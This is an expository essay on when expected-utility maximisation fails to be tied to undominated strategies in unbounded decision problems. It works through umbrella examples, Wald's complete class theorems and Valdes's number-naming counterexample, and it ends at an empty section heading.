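# Where expected-utility maximisation fails to dominate: counterexamples from decision problems without bounds

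## The claim and the terms it uses

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics, statistics and philosophy, of how to choose when the result of a choice is uncertain. An agent who follows it multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. One argument for the theory is that an agent who chooses differently will sometimes follow a plan when another available plan would have done at least as well whatever happened, and better in some cases. The mathematics behind this argument goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The argument is sound for problems with finitely many possibilities, but it can fail when a problem can continue forever, or has infinitely many options or no upper limit on value.

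The claim matters outside statistics because people use it to predict how rational agents, especially advanced artificial ones, will behave. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that self-improving systems converge on a design taken from von Neumann's microeconomics. Yudkowsky (2017) held in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* that an agent that cannot be viewed as maximising expected utility is always giving something up for nothing. More recently, Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* the expectation that advanced agents will maximise expected utility by citing "coherence theorems" and competition, which eliminates agents that others can exploit.

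### One choice, two states

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the theory with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella.

| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It stays dry (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The columns are states. A state is one complete way the facts unknown to the agent could be, and here the only unknown fact is the weather. The rows are strategies. A strategy and a state together fix an outcome, such as "wet" or "dry but encumbered", and the number in each cell is that outcome's utility, a measure of how much the agent wants it. The probabilities the agent gives to the states before choosing are the prior. The expected utility of a strategy is then

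EU(strategy) = sum over all states of P(state) × U(outcome of the strategy in that state),

which for leaving the umbrella is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it scores 5, so this walker takes it.

If the probability of rain is r, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 10(1 − r). The two tie at r = 0.5, so a walker who thinks rain is less likely than that should leave the umbrella behind. A Bayes strategy is one that maximises expected utility under some prior, among all the strategies available. Both rows of the table are Bayes strategies, though they suit different priors.

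A third option is to leave the umbrella and wear suede shoes, which are as good as any others on a dry day but would be ruined by rain. Its utilities are −3 in the rain and 10 in the dry. Leaving the umbrella and wearing ordinary shoes gives 0 and 10, which is better in the rain and equal in the dry. One strategy dominates another when it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, so ordinary shoes dominate suede. A strategy is undominated, or "admissible" in statistics, when no available strategy dominates it.

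This comparison does not use the prior, and it uses only the order of the utilities within each state to show that ordinary shoes dominate suede. Expected utility also depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rescales the umbrella example to utilities of 4 and 4 for taking the umbrella and 2 and 8 for leaving it, which keeps the ranking of outcomes the same. The expected utilities become 4 for taking it and 4.4 for leaving it, so the recommendation changes from taking the umbrella to leaving it.

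Whether an option is undominated can depend on whether randomised strategies are allowed. Suppose the walker also owns a rain hat, worth 2 in the rain and 7 in the dry. Neither of the original options dominates the hat, because it beats the umbrella on a dry day and the bare head on a wet one. Yet no prior makes it the best choice. At r = 0.5 its expected utility is 4.5, against 5 for each of the others. The umbrella also beats it at any higher r, and the bare head at any lower r. Now suppose the walker can toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. This is a randomised strategy, valued in each state by its expected utility there. It is worth 2.5 in the rain and 7.5 in the dry, so it dominates the hat.

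All of this assumes that the probabilities of the states don't depend on the agent's choice. The Newcomb problem is a well-known case where that assumption fails. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expects the agent to also take an open box holding $1,000. Taking both boxes dominates taking one. But if the agent treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of only $101,000. This conflict between dominance and expected value has nothing to do with infinity. The definition of a Bayes strategy removes it by fixing one prior over the states and using it for every strategy.

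### Choices made in steps

Most interesting choices come in a sequence, and the person choosing learns something along the way. Suppose the walker decides at the door whether to take the umbrella. If she leaves it, she sees at the corner whether the sky is dark or clear, and can still go back for the umbrella at a loss of 1. To keep the table small, suppose also that the sky is dark exactly when it will rain.

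A strategy must now be a full plan that covers every point the walker might reach, given what she has seen so far. There are five such plans.

| Whole strategy | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella at the door | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it, walk on whatever the sky | 0 | 10 |
| Leave it, go back whatever the sky | 4 | 4 |
| Leave it, go back only if the sky is dark | 4 | 10 |
| Leave it, go back only if the sky is clear | 0 | 4 |

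The sequence of steps is now a single choice from five rows, and the earlier definitions apply without change. What the walker learns at the corner is represented by the differences between rows. Two rows are undominated: taking the umbrella at once, and going back only if the sky is dark. Walking on regardless was reasonable when there was no second chance, but it is now dominated by the second plan, which uses the information from the corner. When the probability of rain is 0.6, going back only if the sky is dark has an expected utility of 6.4, and it remains the best plan until that probability exceeds 5/6.

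The conversion works for any number of steps, though the tables quickly become very large. An agent who sees one of two signals each day and then takes one of two actions has 4 plans for one day, 64 for two days and 16,384 for three. A sequential decision problem is unbounded if there is no fixed limit on how many steps it can take. A game that lasts until the player decides to stop is unbounded, even if every player eventually stops. Such a problem can have infinitely many whole strategies, in which case there may be no best one.

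Whether the table and the sequence of choices are the same problem is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the story of Ulysses, who can have his crew tie him to the mast or sail past the sirens unrestrained. A table of whole strategies has three rows: be tied up and get home humiliated, sail free and stay with the sirens for ever, or sail free and get home with dignity. Ulysses likes the last best but cannot count on it, because he expects to stay once he hears the singing. Planning from the table alone assumes that the agent will carry out whatever plan it picks. Some agents can ensure this by binding, which means making a plan that their later selves cannot revise. Others can only take, at each step, the action with the highest expected utility from there on. This is called stepwise maximising, and over infinitely many steps the result need not be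 a Bayes strategy.

### Three readings of the claim

"Maximise expected utility or be dominated" can mean at least three things:

1. A maximiser's strategy dominates every other strategy.
2. Every undominated strategy is a Bayes strategy.
3. Every Bayes strategy is undominated.

A maximiser can do worse than someone who chose differently, though people who hear the claim for the first time often take it to mean that the maximiser beats everyone else. In the umbrella example, the walker who maximises with rain at 0.6 takes the umbrella and gets 5, but if the day stays dry, the walker who left it at home gets 10. Neither strategy dominates the other. Likewise, in the two-step version, the maximiser's plan of watching the sky gives 4 in the rain, while the cautious plan gives 5. Duanmu and Roy (2016) point out in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that two procedures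 are in general incomparable, since each may do better in some state. The maximiser does have the highest average under its own prior, but this is true by definition and gives nobody with a different prior a reason to switch.

The main interest is in two statements that connect undominated strategies with Bayes strategies. They are converses, and either can fail while the other holds. The first is that every undominated strategy is a Bayes strategy, so an agent who avoids dominated strategies behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with some prior. The rain hat example shows that this requires randomised strategies even when there are only two states. The second is that every Bayes strategy is undominated, which also requires a proviso. For a walker who is certain the day will be dry, suede shoes and ordinary shoes have the same expected utility, 10, so wearing suede is a Bayes strategy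 even though it is dominated. If her prior gives rain any positive probability, ordinary shoes have the higher expected utility and wearing suede is no longer a Bayes strategy.

With those provisos, both statements hold when everything is finite. Duanmu and Roy state the result in statistical terms, where a "parameter" is a state and "loss" is utility with the sign reversed. If there are finitely many parameters and the loss is finite, every admissible procedure is Bayes, and every procedure that is Bayes under a prior with weight on each parameter is admissible. They add that this relationship already fails when the parameter can be any point on a line or in a plane. The eight unbounded problems that follow each test one of the two statements. The idea that a maximiser dominates everyone else can be refuted without them.

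### The conjecture

Loose versions of the claim are hard to refute because it is unclear what would count as a counterexample. Valdes (2023) set out to fix this in *Let's Look for Coherence Theorems*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 7 May 2023. Valdes started from the intuition that any agent playing a game does best to act as a Bayesian maximiser, and could become strictly better off by turning into one. The precise version, stated for what the post calls an iterative game, is that "any strategy that is not a utility maximisation is dominated by some other strategy."

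An iterative game has one player and infinitely many turns. A hidden state holds everything the player does not know, including the results of dice not yet rolled. At the start of each turn the player receives some information, which depends on the hidden state and the player's earlier actions, and then acts. The hidden state and the infinite series of actions together determine the outcome. Outcomes are partially ordered, which means that "better" is transitive but the player may be unable to rank some pairs. A strategy assigns an action to each combination of information and history, and the player forgets nothing. Dominance is as defined above, with better outcomes in place of higher utilities. A strategy is a utility maximisation if it has the highest expected utility of all strategies under some prior over the hidden states and some utility function that respects the order of outcomes.

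Games that end early also fit the model, since the remaining turns can be empty. In Valdes's example, someone rolls a twenty-sided die and tells the player only the last digit. The player then passes or bets one point that a second roll will be higher. There are 400 states, one for each pair of rolls, and three outcomes: −1, 0 and +1. With ten possible digits, there are 2^10 = 1,024 strategies. A player who thinks the dice are fair should bet on the digits 1 to 4, is indifferent at 5, and should pass on the rest. But all 1,024 strategies are undominated, because whatever the digit, a bet wins for some second rolls and loses for others. Each strategy also maximises expected utility under a prior on which the second die tends to fall high after the digits where the strategy bets and low after the others, so the conjecture is true of this game but doesn't rule out any strategy.

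In the umbrella table, the utilities were given and only the prior could vary. Here both can vary, so it is easier for a strategy to count as expected-utility maximisation. For example, if only the order of outcomes matters, the rain hat's utilities without the coin can change from 2 and 7 to 4 and 9 while the other utilities stay the same. At even odds, the hat then has an expected utility of 6.5, against 5 for each of its rivals, so choosing it maximises expected utility. A counterexample to the conjecture must therefore be an undominated strategy that is not best under any combination of prior and permitted utility function.

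The conjecture is also weaker than the intuition behind it in one respect. It requires that some strategy dominate any strategy that does not maximise expected utility, but the dominating strategy need not be a maximiser itself. Duanmu and Roy give a problem with a single state in which the agent picks a loss greater than 0 and at most 1. Half the chosen loss would always have been better, so every strategy is dominated and none maximises expected utility. A statement of the conjecture's form is therefore true of this problem, even though the agent has no maximising strategy to switch to.

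The conjecture as stated is false. Valdes refuted it in the same post with a game in which the player either declines to bet or has to name a whole number different from a hidden one.

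## Why the claim holds when everything is finite

Valdes's number-naming game has infinitely many states and infinitely many strategies. If there are finitely many of each and the agent may randomise, every undominated strategy is a Bayes strategy. The proof is short and mostly geometric, but several of its steps rely on assumptions that an infinite problem can violate.

### From an undominated strategy to a prior

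Suppose there are two states. Strategy A is worth 3 in the first state and 0 in the second, and strategy B is worth 0 and 3. We can plot these as the points (3, 0) and (0, 3) on a plane. The agent can reach any point (3q, 3 − 3q) on the line between them by choosing A with probability q and B otherwise.

Now add a safe strategy C, worth 1 in both states. Neither A nor B dominates C, since each is worth 0 in one state. But a fair coin between A and B is worth 1.5 in both, so it dominates C, as does any coin with q strictly between 1/3 and 2/3. C is also not best under any prior. If the first state has probability p, the expected utilities of A, B and C are 3p, 3(1 − p) and 1, and the larger of the first two is always at least 1.5.

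If C is worth 2 in both states, a mixture of A and B can no longer dominate it, because 3q ≥ 2 and 3 − 3q ≥ 2 cannot both hold. C is then a Bayes strategy for every p from 1/3 to 2/3. At the borderline value of 1.5, C lies on the line between A and B. It is still undominated, but it is optimal only at p = 1/2, where all three strategies tie. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, call such a strategy redundant, because a mixture of the others has the same utility in every state. They show that in a finite problem a strategy is the only best choice under some prior exactly when it is neither dominated nor redundant.

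The general proof uses the same picture with n states. Each strategy gives a list of n utilities, which is a point in n-dimensional space. Randomising adds every point between the original ones, so the available points form a convex set S, one that contains the line segment between any two of its members. Let x be the point of an undominated strategy, and let Q be the set of points higher than x in every state. No point of S lies in Q, because a strategy there would dominate x.

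Q is convex as well. The separating hyperplane theorem states that a flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can always divide two convex sets that have no point in common, leaving one on each side. In algebra, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, such that

w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ ≤ w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ for every s in S and every y in Q.

None of these weights is negative. If w₁ were negative, raising y₁ without limit would keep y inside Q but eventually make the right-hand side smaller than the left. Since Q contains points as close to x as one likes, the inequality also holds with x in place of y. Dividing each weight by their sum makes them add up to 1, so they form a prior, and x has the highest expected utility under it. For C = (2, 2), one dividing line consists of the points whose coordinates add up to 4, and it gives the prior (1/2, 1/2). Tilting the line around C until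 it touches A or B gives the rest of the range.

The argument does not require the weights to be beliefs. Cheng and Börgers point out that one can read the "states" as the members of a society and the strategies as social policies. The same theorem implies that a policy maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities if no lottery over the other policies would be better for someone and worse for nobody. In that case the weights measure how much each person counts. In a decision problem, the theorem shows that the strategy is best under some prior, which need not be the agent's own.

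The prior from the proof may also give some states probability zero. Cheng and Börgers prove that with finitely many strategies one can always choose a prior that gives every state positive probability, which they say the statistical literature does not seem to have noticed. With infinitely many strategies this can fail, even when there are only two states. Suppose the agent may pick any pair of non-negative utilities (a, b) with a² + b² ≤ 1. The choice (0, 1) is undominated, since no other available pair gives a utility of 1 in the second state. But it is optimal only for an agent who gives the first state probability zero. If the first state has any positive probability, a short enough move along the circle adds more expected utility from the first state than it loses from the second.

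Another version of the proof, which Cheng and Börgers take from a 1975 paper by Fishburn, uses one axis for each rival strategy instead of one for each state. With C = (1, 1) again, switching from C to A gains 3p − 1 in expectation, and switching to B gains 2 − 3p. These gains always add up to 1, so at least one is positive for every p, and C is never optimal. For the same reason, choosing between A and B with a fair coin gains 0.5 over C whatever the prior. In general, if under every prior some switch away from a strategy is profitable, a separating hyperplane gives the weights of a single mixture of rivals that dominates that strategy.

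This version needs only as many dimensions as there are rival strategies, so it works for any number of states. An undominated strategy that is optimal under no prior therefore requires infinitely many strategies to randomise over, not just infinitely many states. A problem with infinitely many steps has infinitely many strategies if each step offers at least two actions.

### When only the order of outcomes matters

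In Valdes's conjecture, the utilities can vary as well as the prior, which is why the rain hat could be optimal without the coin. C can become optimal in the same way. Suppose the numbers 0, 1 and 3 in the first version of the example show only the order of the outcomes, from worst to best. Replacing each number by its square root keeps the order and changes 3 to about 1.73. The fair coin is now worth about 0.87 in each state, less than the 1 that C guarantees, and C is optimal for any p between about 0.42 and 0.58.

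The square root works because it is concave, meaning it rises more and more slowly. This makes the step from worst to middling count for more relative to the step from middling to best. Economists represent risk aversion this way, and C is the safe option.

Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, prove that the effect is general. In any finite problem, transforming the utilities in each state by a strictly increasing concave function leaves every undominated strategy undominated. The only other transformations with this property are the trivial ones that make all utilities constant. Concave functions have it because a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function, so a mixture that dominates C after the transformation must have dominated it before. A convex function can make an undominated strategy dominated.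 Squaring the utilities turns A into (9, 0) and the better version of C, worth 2 in both states, into (4, 4). The fair coin is then worth 4.5, so it dominates C.

A similar result holds in games. A strategy is rationalizable if a player can defend it while assuming that the other players reason in the same way. Weinstein found in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* that the set of rationalizable strategies grows as players become more risk-averse and reaches an upper bound when they are extremely risk-averse.

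For a single choice, Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, showed that a strategy maximises expected utility, for some prior and some utility function that respects the order of outcomes, exactly when it is not Börgers-dominated. A strategy is Börgers-dominated if, for every non-empty set of states, some other strategy dominates it when only those states count. The dominating strategy may differ from one set to the next, but it may not be a mixture. Guarino (2023) restates this definition in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*.

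C = (1, 1) passes this test because neither A nor B dominates it over the two states together. The suede shoes from the umbrella example also pass, because nothing dominates them on dry days alone. The strategy (1, 1) fails when the alternatives are instead (1, 2) and (2, 0). The alternative (1, 2) dominates it over both states together and over the second state alone, and (2, 0) dominates it over the first state alone. No combination of a prior and an increasing utility function can then make it optimal.

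The hyperplane proof is enough to derive the half of this result that bears on Valdes's conjecture. Take a finite problem in which the agent can rank all the outcomes, and a strategy C that no single strategy dominates. Let m be the number of rival strategies that do not match C in every state. Choose a utility function so concave that dropping one place in the ranking lowers utility by more than m times what rising from the same place to the top would add. In any mixture of these rivals, at least one has a weight of 1/m or more. That rival does not dominate C, so it is worse than C in some state, and in that state its loss outweighs everything the other rivals can add. So no mixture dominates C, and by the hyperplane proof C is optimal under some prior. The conjecture is therefore true of every finite problem whose outcomes are fully ranked, even without randomised strategies.

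Guarino extends Börgers's result to finite games played in steps. The strategy must now maximise expected utility from every decision point it can reach, including points that the agent had thought impossible. A strategy passes the corresponding test if it is not Börgers-dominated at any of those points, counting only the states that are still possible there. In the two-step umbrella problem, one plan is to leave the umbrella and walk on whatever the sky looks like. As a row in the table, this plan passes Börgers's test because it is optimal for someone certain of a dry day. It fails Guarino's test because, once that person stands at the corner under a dark sky, rain is the only state left, and going back is worth 4 against 0 for walking on.

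### From a prior to an undominated strategy

The converse, that every Bayes strategy is undominated, has a simpler proof. Suppose strategy T dominates strategy S, and let d(s) be the amount by which T is better in state s. This amount is never negative and is positive somewhere. The difference between the two expected utilities is

EU(T) − EU(S) = sum over all states of P(s) × d(s).

No term in this sum is negative. If the prior gives some weight to a state where T is better, at least one term is positive, so S is not a Bayes strategy under that prior. This is why any chance of rain rules out the suede shoes.

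The argument uses no geometry and no randomising, so much of it carries over to infinite problems. It does have four requirements:

1. A maximum must exist. Where none does, as for Duanmu and Roy's agent who picks a loss greater than 0, the statement is true only because it applies to nothing.
2. Expected utilities must be finite. If S and T both have infinite expected utility, T can be better in every state without having the higher expectation, since infinity minus infinity has no definite value.
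3. The prior must give positive probability to the event that T is better. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the prior is uniform. T is worth 1 everywhere, and S is worth 1 except at exactly 0.5, where it is worth 0. T dominates S, yet both have an expected utility of 1.
4. With infinitely many states, probabilities must in general be countably additive, meaning that the probability of a union of countably many exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. The event that T is better is the union of the events that it is better by more than 1, by more than 1/2, by more than 1/3, and so on. If the union has positive probability, countable additivity ensures that one of these events does too. If T is better by more than 1/k with probability q, its expected utility is higher by at least q/k. Under a prior that is only finitely additive, every event in the series can have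 probability zero while the union does not.

The third requirement looks hard to meet when the states form a continuum, since no prior can give positive probability to uncountably many points. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, describe two ways around this. The first uses a prior that gives every interval positive probability and utilities that vary continuously with the state. If T is better than S at one point, it is then also better on a small interval around that point, and that interval has positive probability. The second requires S to be the only best strategy under its prior. S is then undominated even if the prior gives most states zero probability, because any strategy that dominated S would do at least as well in expectation and so would also be best.

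### Wald's conditions for infinite problems

Wald's complete class theorems prove that the link survives in some infinite problems. A class of strategies is complete if every available strategy outside it is dominated by one inside it. It is essentially complete if, for every available strategy outside it, some strategy inside does at least as well in every state. An agent who considers only the strategies in an essentially complete class therefore gives nothing up.

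Wald's setting included problems with many steps. As Duanmu and Roy explain, his statistician looks at observations one at a time and decides after each whether to stop and act or to continue, possibly at a cost. The statistician does not have to fix the number of observations beforehand, so a problem can have no limit on its number of steps and still fall under the theorem. For problems of this kind with a compact set of states, Wald showed that the Bayes strategies form an essentially complete class.

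The conditions are demanding. Duanmu and Roy state them for the case of a single observation:

- The set of states is compact, where two states count as close only if no strategy's expected utility differs much between them.
- The set of strategies and the set of actions are compact in a similar sense.
- In every state, a probability density describes the observations, and it is positive almost everywhere, so practically no observation rules a state out.

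When everything is finite, every undominated strategy is a Bayes strategy. If each prior also has only one best strategy, the non-randomised Bayes strategies form a complete class.

Compactness in this sense lets a finite problem approximate an infinite one. For any margin e, there is a finite grid of states such that every other state can be matched to a grid state where each strategy's utility differs by at most e. Let x be an undominated strategy. If some rival beat x by more than 3e at every grid state, it would beat x by more than e at every other state, because moving off the grid changes each of the two utilities by at most e. The rival would then dominate x, so no such rival exists. The hyperplane argument, applied to the grid, then gives a prior under which x comes within 3e of the best expected utility.

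Shrinking the margin to zero gives an infinite sequence of priors on finer and finer grids. Because the set of states is compact, a subsequence of these priors converges to a prior. Because utilities are continuous in the state, the expected utilities converge along this subsequence too, so x is exactly optimal under the limiting prior.

If the states are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ..., this last step can fail. Suppose a sequence of priors spreads probability evenly over the first ten numbers, then the first hundred, then the first thousand, and so on. The probability of each number falls towards zero, so the sequence has no countably additive prior as its limit. For this kind of reason, some familiar estimators of an unknown mean are undominated but not Bayes. Statisticians have used infinitesimal or finitely additive priors to restore the connection between being undominated and being Bayes.

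Wald also requires the sets of actions and strategies to be compact, which ensures that each prior has a best strategy and that a series of ever better strategies has a limit the agent can choose. Duanmu and Roy's agent cannot choose such a limit, because it must accept some loss greater than zero. The positive density matters for the uniqueness of the best strategy. Without it, an observation could have probability zero under the agent's prior, and all responses to that observation would then be equally good in expectation. Uniqueness secures the converse, since a strategy that is the only best one under its prior is undominated.

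Not all of these finiteness assumptions are necessary. Duanmu and Roy prove that if the set of states is compact and each strategy's expected loss is finite and continuous in the state, a strategy is Bayes exactly when no rival beats it by some fixed margin in every state. Every undominated strategy meets this condition and is therefore Bayes. Their result does not require the set of strategies to be compact or the observations to have densities.

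Wald also proved a weaker theorem that does not need a compact set of states. It requires a compact set of strategies and a mild form of continuity, under which the expected loss of a limiting strategy cannot jump upwards. Then, for every strategy, there is another that does at least as well in every state and is almost Bayes, meaning that for any positive margin, some prior puts its expected loss within that margin of the lowest possible. The prior may have to change as the margin shrinks, so the strategy may not be optimal under any single prior.

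## Naming a number that must not match a hidden one

Wald's theorems all restrict the strategies or the states. The game that Valdes used against the conjecture in *Let's Look for Coherence Theorems* has infinitely many of both, and the theorems do not cover it.

A whole number h is hidden from the player. On the first turn, the player either passes, which ends the game with an outcome of 0, or plays. If they play, they choose between "increment" and "stop" on each later turn, and the number of increments before they stop is the number they name. They lose if it equals h and win otherwise. They learn nothing about h before they stop.

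The only rule about payoffs is that winning is better than passing and passing is better than losing. Valdes remarks that losing could mean death and the loss of everything, while winning could mean a cookie. Let passing have utility 0, winning b and losing −a, where a and b can be any positive numbers.

| Strategy | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ... |
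| Name 0 | −a | b | b | b | ... |
| Name 1 | b | −a | b | b | ... |
| Name 2 | b | b | −a | b | ... |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |

Each turn offers only two actions, but naming the number n takes n + 2 turns, so the game has no maximum length and the table has infinitely many rows.

### Passing is undominated but never optimal

A player who does not pass names some number k. If h is k, that player loses, while passing would have given 0. So no row of the table dominates passing.

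Now take any prior and let p(k) be the probability that h = k. The expected utility of naming k is

b × (1 − p(k)) − a × p(k) = b − (a + b) × p(k),

which is positive whenever p(k) is below b/(a + b). Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most (a + b)/b numbers can have a probability of b/(a + b) or higher. All the others are better choices than passing. Since the prior, a and b were arbitrary, passing maximises expected utility under no prior and no permitted utilities, and the conjecture is false.

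With a = 1000 and b = 1, the threshold is 1/1001. At most 1,001 numbers can have a probability that high, so at least one of the first 1,002 is worth naming. A player who thinks h is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9,999 expects about 0.90 from naming any number in that range, and 1 from naming 10,000.

The result depends on h having infinitely many possible values. If h must be one of N numbers and the player thinks them equally likely, passing is optimal when a is at least (N − 1)b. The conjecture lets us choose the utilities, so we can make the loss large enough for any finite N, but no finite loss is large enough when there are infinitely many numbers.

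Gafarov and Salcedo (2014), in *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion*, derive the same figure from a general result about finite problems. They use the ratio from the proof in the last section, which is the utility lost by dropping one place divided by the utility gained by rising to the top. Let K be the number of options or the number of states, whichever is smaller. If the ratio is always at least K − 1, a mixture can dominate an option only when some single option in the mixture already does. For passing in the N-number game, the ratio is a/b and K is N, so the condition is again that a be at least (N − 1)b. Gafarov and Salcedo point out that the required risk aversion grows without limit as the problem gets larger.

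### What happens if the player never stops

The rules also need to cover a player who increments forever. Valdes treats this as naming one particular number, chosen arbitrarily, so never stopping has the same row in the table as naming that number and the proof is unaffected. The proof would also hold if a player who never stopped always lost.

The counterexample would fail under a rule that made never stopping a win in every state, because never stopping would then always be worth b and would dominate passing. One argument for such a rule is that never stopping is the natural limit of strategies that name higher and higher numbers, and in each state those strategies all win once the number is past h. Valdes's rule makes the result of never stopping differ from the limit of their results in one state.

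The compactness conditions in the last section exclude gaps of this kind. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, treats games played with whole numbers as the typical case that lacks compactness.

### Choosing the number at random

Valdes compares passing only with strategies that do not randomise. Suppose instead that the player names one of N numbers, each with probability 1/N. If h is among the N, the expected utility is b − (a + b)/N. If it isn't, the player is certain to win b. Both figures are positive when N is greater than (a + b)/b, so for given a and b a randomised strategy dominates passing. With a = 1000 and b = 1, choosing among 1,002 numbers guarantees an expected gain of at least about 0.001 in every state. The guaranteed gain rises to 0.5 with 2,002 numbers and 0.9 with 10,010.

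The player can use a chance device to stop with probability 1/2000 on each turn, without fixing a list in advance. Each number then has at most a 1/2000 chance of being named, so the player's expected utility is at least 1 − 1001/2000, or just under 0.5, whatever h is. The player eventually stops with probability one, so the rule for never stopping doesn't affect the expected utility.

This considerably weakens the counterexample for an agent whose utilities are already settled. Even with no view about which hidden numbers are likely, such an agent can see that passing gives up an expected gain in every state.

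If the outcomes are only ranked, the objection is harder to make. Any mixture that doesn't always pass names some number k with a positive probability q. When h = k, its expected utility is at most b − (a + b)q, which is negative if a is large enough compared with b. For example, the mixture over 2,002 numbers does worse than passing in some states once a exceeds 2001b. For each a and b there is a mixture that dominates passing, but no mixture does so for all of them. Someone who criticises a player for passing therefore can't name the better strategy until they know the player's attitude to risk. Valdes's conjecture was meant to derive a utility function from the avoidance of dominated strategies, so assuming known utilities from the start would be circular.

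The random stopper just described, who stops on each turn with probability 1/2000, is undominated, even by other randomised strategies. Suppose a rival does at least as well in every state. The stopper's expected utility approaches b as h grows, and a rival that passed with any positive probability would fall short of that for large enough h, so the rival must always play. To do at least as well when h = k, it must name k no more often than the stopper does. This holds for every k, and each player's probabilities of naming the various numbers add up to 1, so the two strategies must be identical.

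The stopper's strategy is also not a Bayes strategy. Under any countably additive prior, the stopper has some positive chance m of matching h, because the stopper names every number with positive probability. Some number always has a prior probability below m, and naming it carries a smaller risk of losing. This holds for all a and b. The argument relies on countable additivity, since a prior that gave every number probability zero would also make the stopper's chance of a match zero. A better-known example from statistics of a strategy that remains undominated when randomising is allowed is the usual estimate of an unknown mean.

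### Losses that depend on the number

In Valdes's game a match costs the same whatever the number. Now let the loss from a match at n be L(n), and let winning still be worth b. Passing is optimal under a prior p if naming n never has a positive expected utility:

b − (b + L(n)) × p(n) ≤ 0, or p(n) ≥ b/(b + L(n)), for every n.

The right-hand side, which we call t(n), is the smallest probability of a match that makes n not worth naming. A prior can give every number n a probability of at least t(n) exactly when the sum of all the t(n) is at most 1. If the sum is less than 1, the prior can divide the remaining probability among the numbers in any way.

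The condition for a mixture to dominate passing is almost the mirror image. Suppose the mixture names n with probability q(n). It does at least as well as passing in every state if q(n) ≤ t(n) for every n, and better in some state if q(n) < t(n) for some n. Since the q(n) add up to 1, such a mixture exists exactly when the t(n) add up to more than 1. Mixing in passing does not help, because it scales both sides of each inequality down equally.

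So passing is a Bayes strategy when the sum is at most 1, and a mixture dominates it when the sum is greater than 1. With b = 1 and losses of 1, 2, 3, ... for the numbers 0, 1, 2, ..., the first three terms of the sum are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which already add up to 13/12. A mixture that names 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 6/13, 4/13 and 3/13 has an expected utility of 1/13 if h is one of these numbers, and 1 otherwise. If the losses are instead 1, 3, 7, 15, ..., where each loss is twice the previous one plus 1, the terms are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, ..., which add up to exactly 1. Passing is then optimal under the prior with those probabilities, and naming any number has an expected utility of 0.

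Constant losses make every term the same, so the sum is infinite. The sum is also infinite for any losses with an upper limit, because the terms then never fall below some positive amount. Passing can therefore be a Bayes strategy only if the possible losses grow without limit.

This also shows that the original counterexample depends on having a single losing outcome. If losing at each number were a separate outcome, with higher numbers ranked worse, we could assign utilities of −1, −3, −7 and so on, and passing would maximise expected utility. In a related result, Gafarov and Salcedo show that suitable utilities exist in some infinite problems if they only have to respect the agent's ranking within each state. Their corresponding result for utilities that must also respect a ranking across states is for finite problems.

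### Objections and replies

Valdes wrote the post in response to Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which argued that none of the theorems usually cited shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Readers mostly accepted Valdes's proof but disputed its importance.

One commenter thought the definition of dominance was too strict. Passing is undominated merely because a bet can lose, however good the odds or large the prize. A player who always guards against the worst case would never be dominated either, but would miss out on free money. The commenter admitted they couldn't state this complaint without it turning into "if you don't maximise expected utility, you won't have the maximum expected utility".

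Valdes agreed that covering all undominated strategies might be too ambitious, but replied that "undominated" was the best formal translation of the original intuition and that the complete class theorem uses it too. Valdes also objected that talk of good odds assumes the agent has odds to reason with, which the conjecture was supposed to establish.

Randomising partly resolves this, because the odds in the 2,002-number strategy come from the player's own chance device, not from a belief about h. The commenter can then argue without circularity that, for given utilities, passing gives up at least 0.5 in expectation in every state. The argument still assumes part of the theory, namely that the player values chances by their expected utility.

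A second objection was that such cases would disappear in richer environments. The commenter suggested that a simple rule such as "never bet" may work in a small artificial game, but that in a world where anything could happen, a maximiser would find some way to gain more. On this view, undominated strategies should cluster around expected-utility maximisation as environments become more complex.

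Valdes raised several difficulties. Adding rules that don't affect the outcome makes a game more complex, but the counterexample still works. The set of strategies is often infinite, so a claim about what share of them maximise expected utility needs a way to measure that share. Even if true, a claim about most undominated strategies would be much weaker than what people usually mean by a coherence theorem.

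The commenter then revised the suggestion to say that undominated strategies come close to maximising expected utility when the agent's preferences are simple compared with its world. They added this condition because an agent with enough gaps in its ranking of outcomes can escape criticism. For example, someone who turns down a first suitor and then refuses every later one as inferior ends up unmarried, but no other course dominates theirs if they cannot compare being unmarried with any of the possible marriages. Valdes replied that the preferences in the number game are already very simple, with three outcomes in a fixed order, and that the game's rules could be made as elaborate as one likes without changing those preferences.

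The two also didn't agree on how to measure complexity. Valdes meant the length of the shortest program that implements the game, while the commenter meant something like the size of the world or the variety of possible strategies. Without a definition, the conjecture about rich environments remains an intuition. The number game is evidence against its simplest versions, but it doesn't show that such strategies are common in environments people care about.

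### Games with a limit on their length

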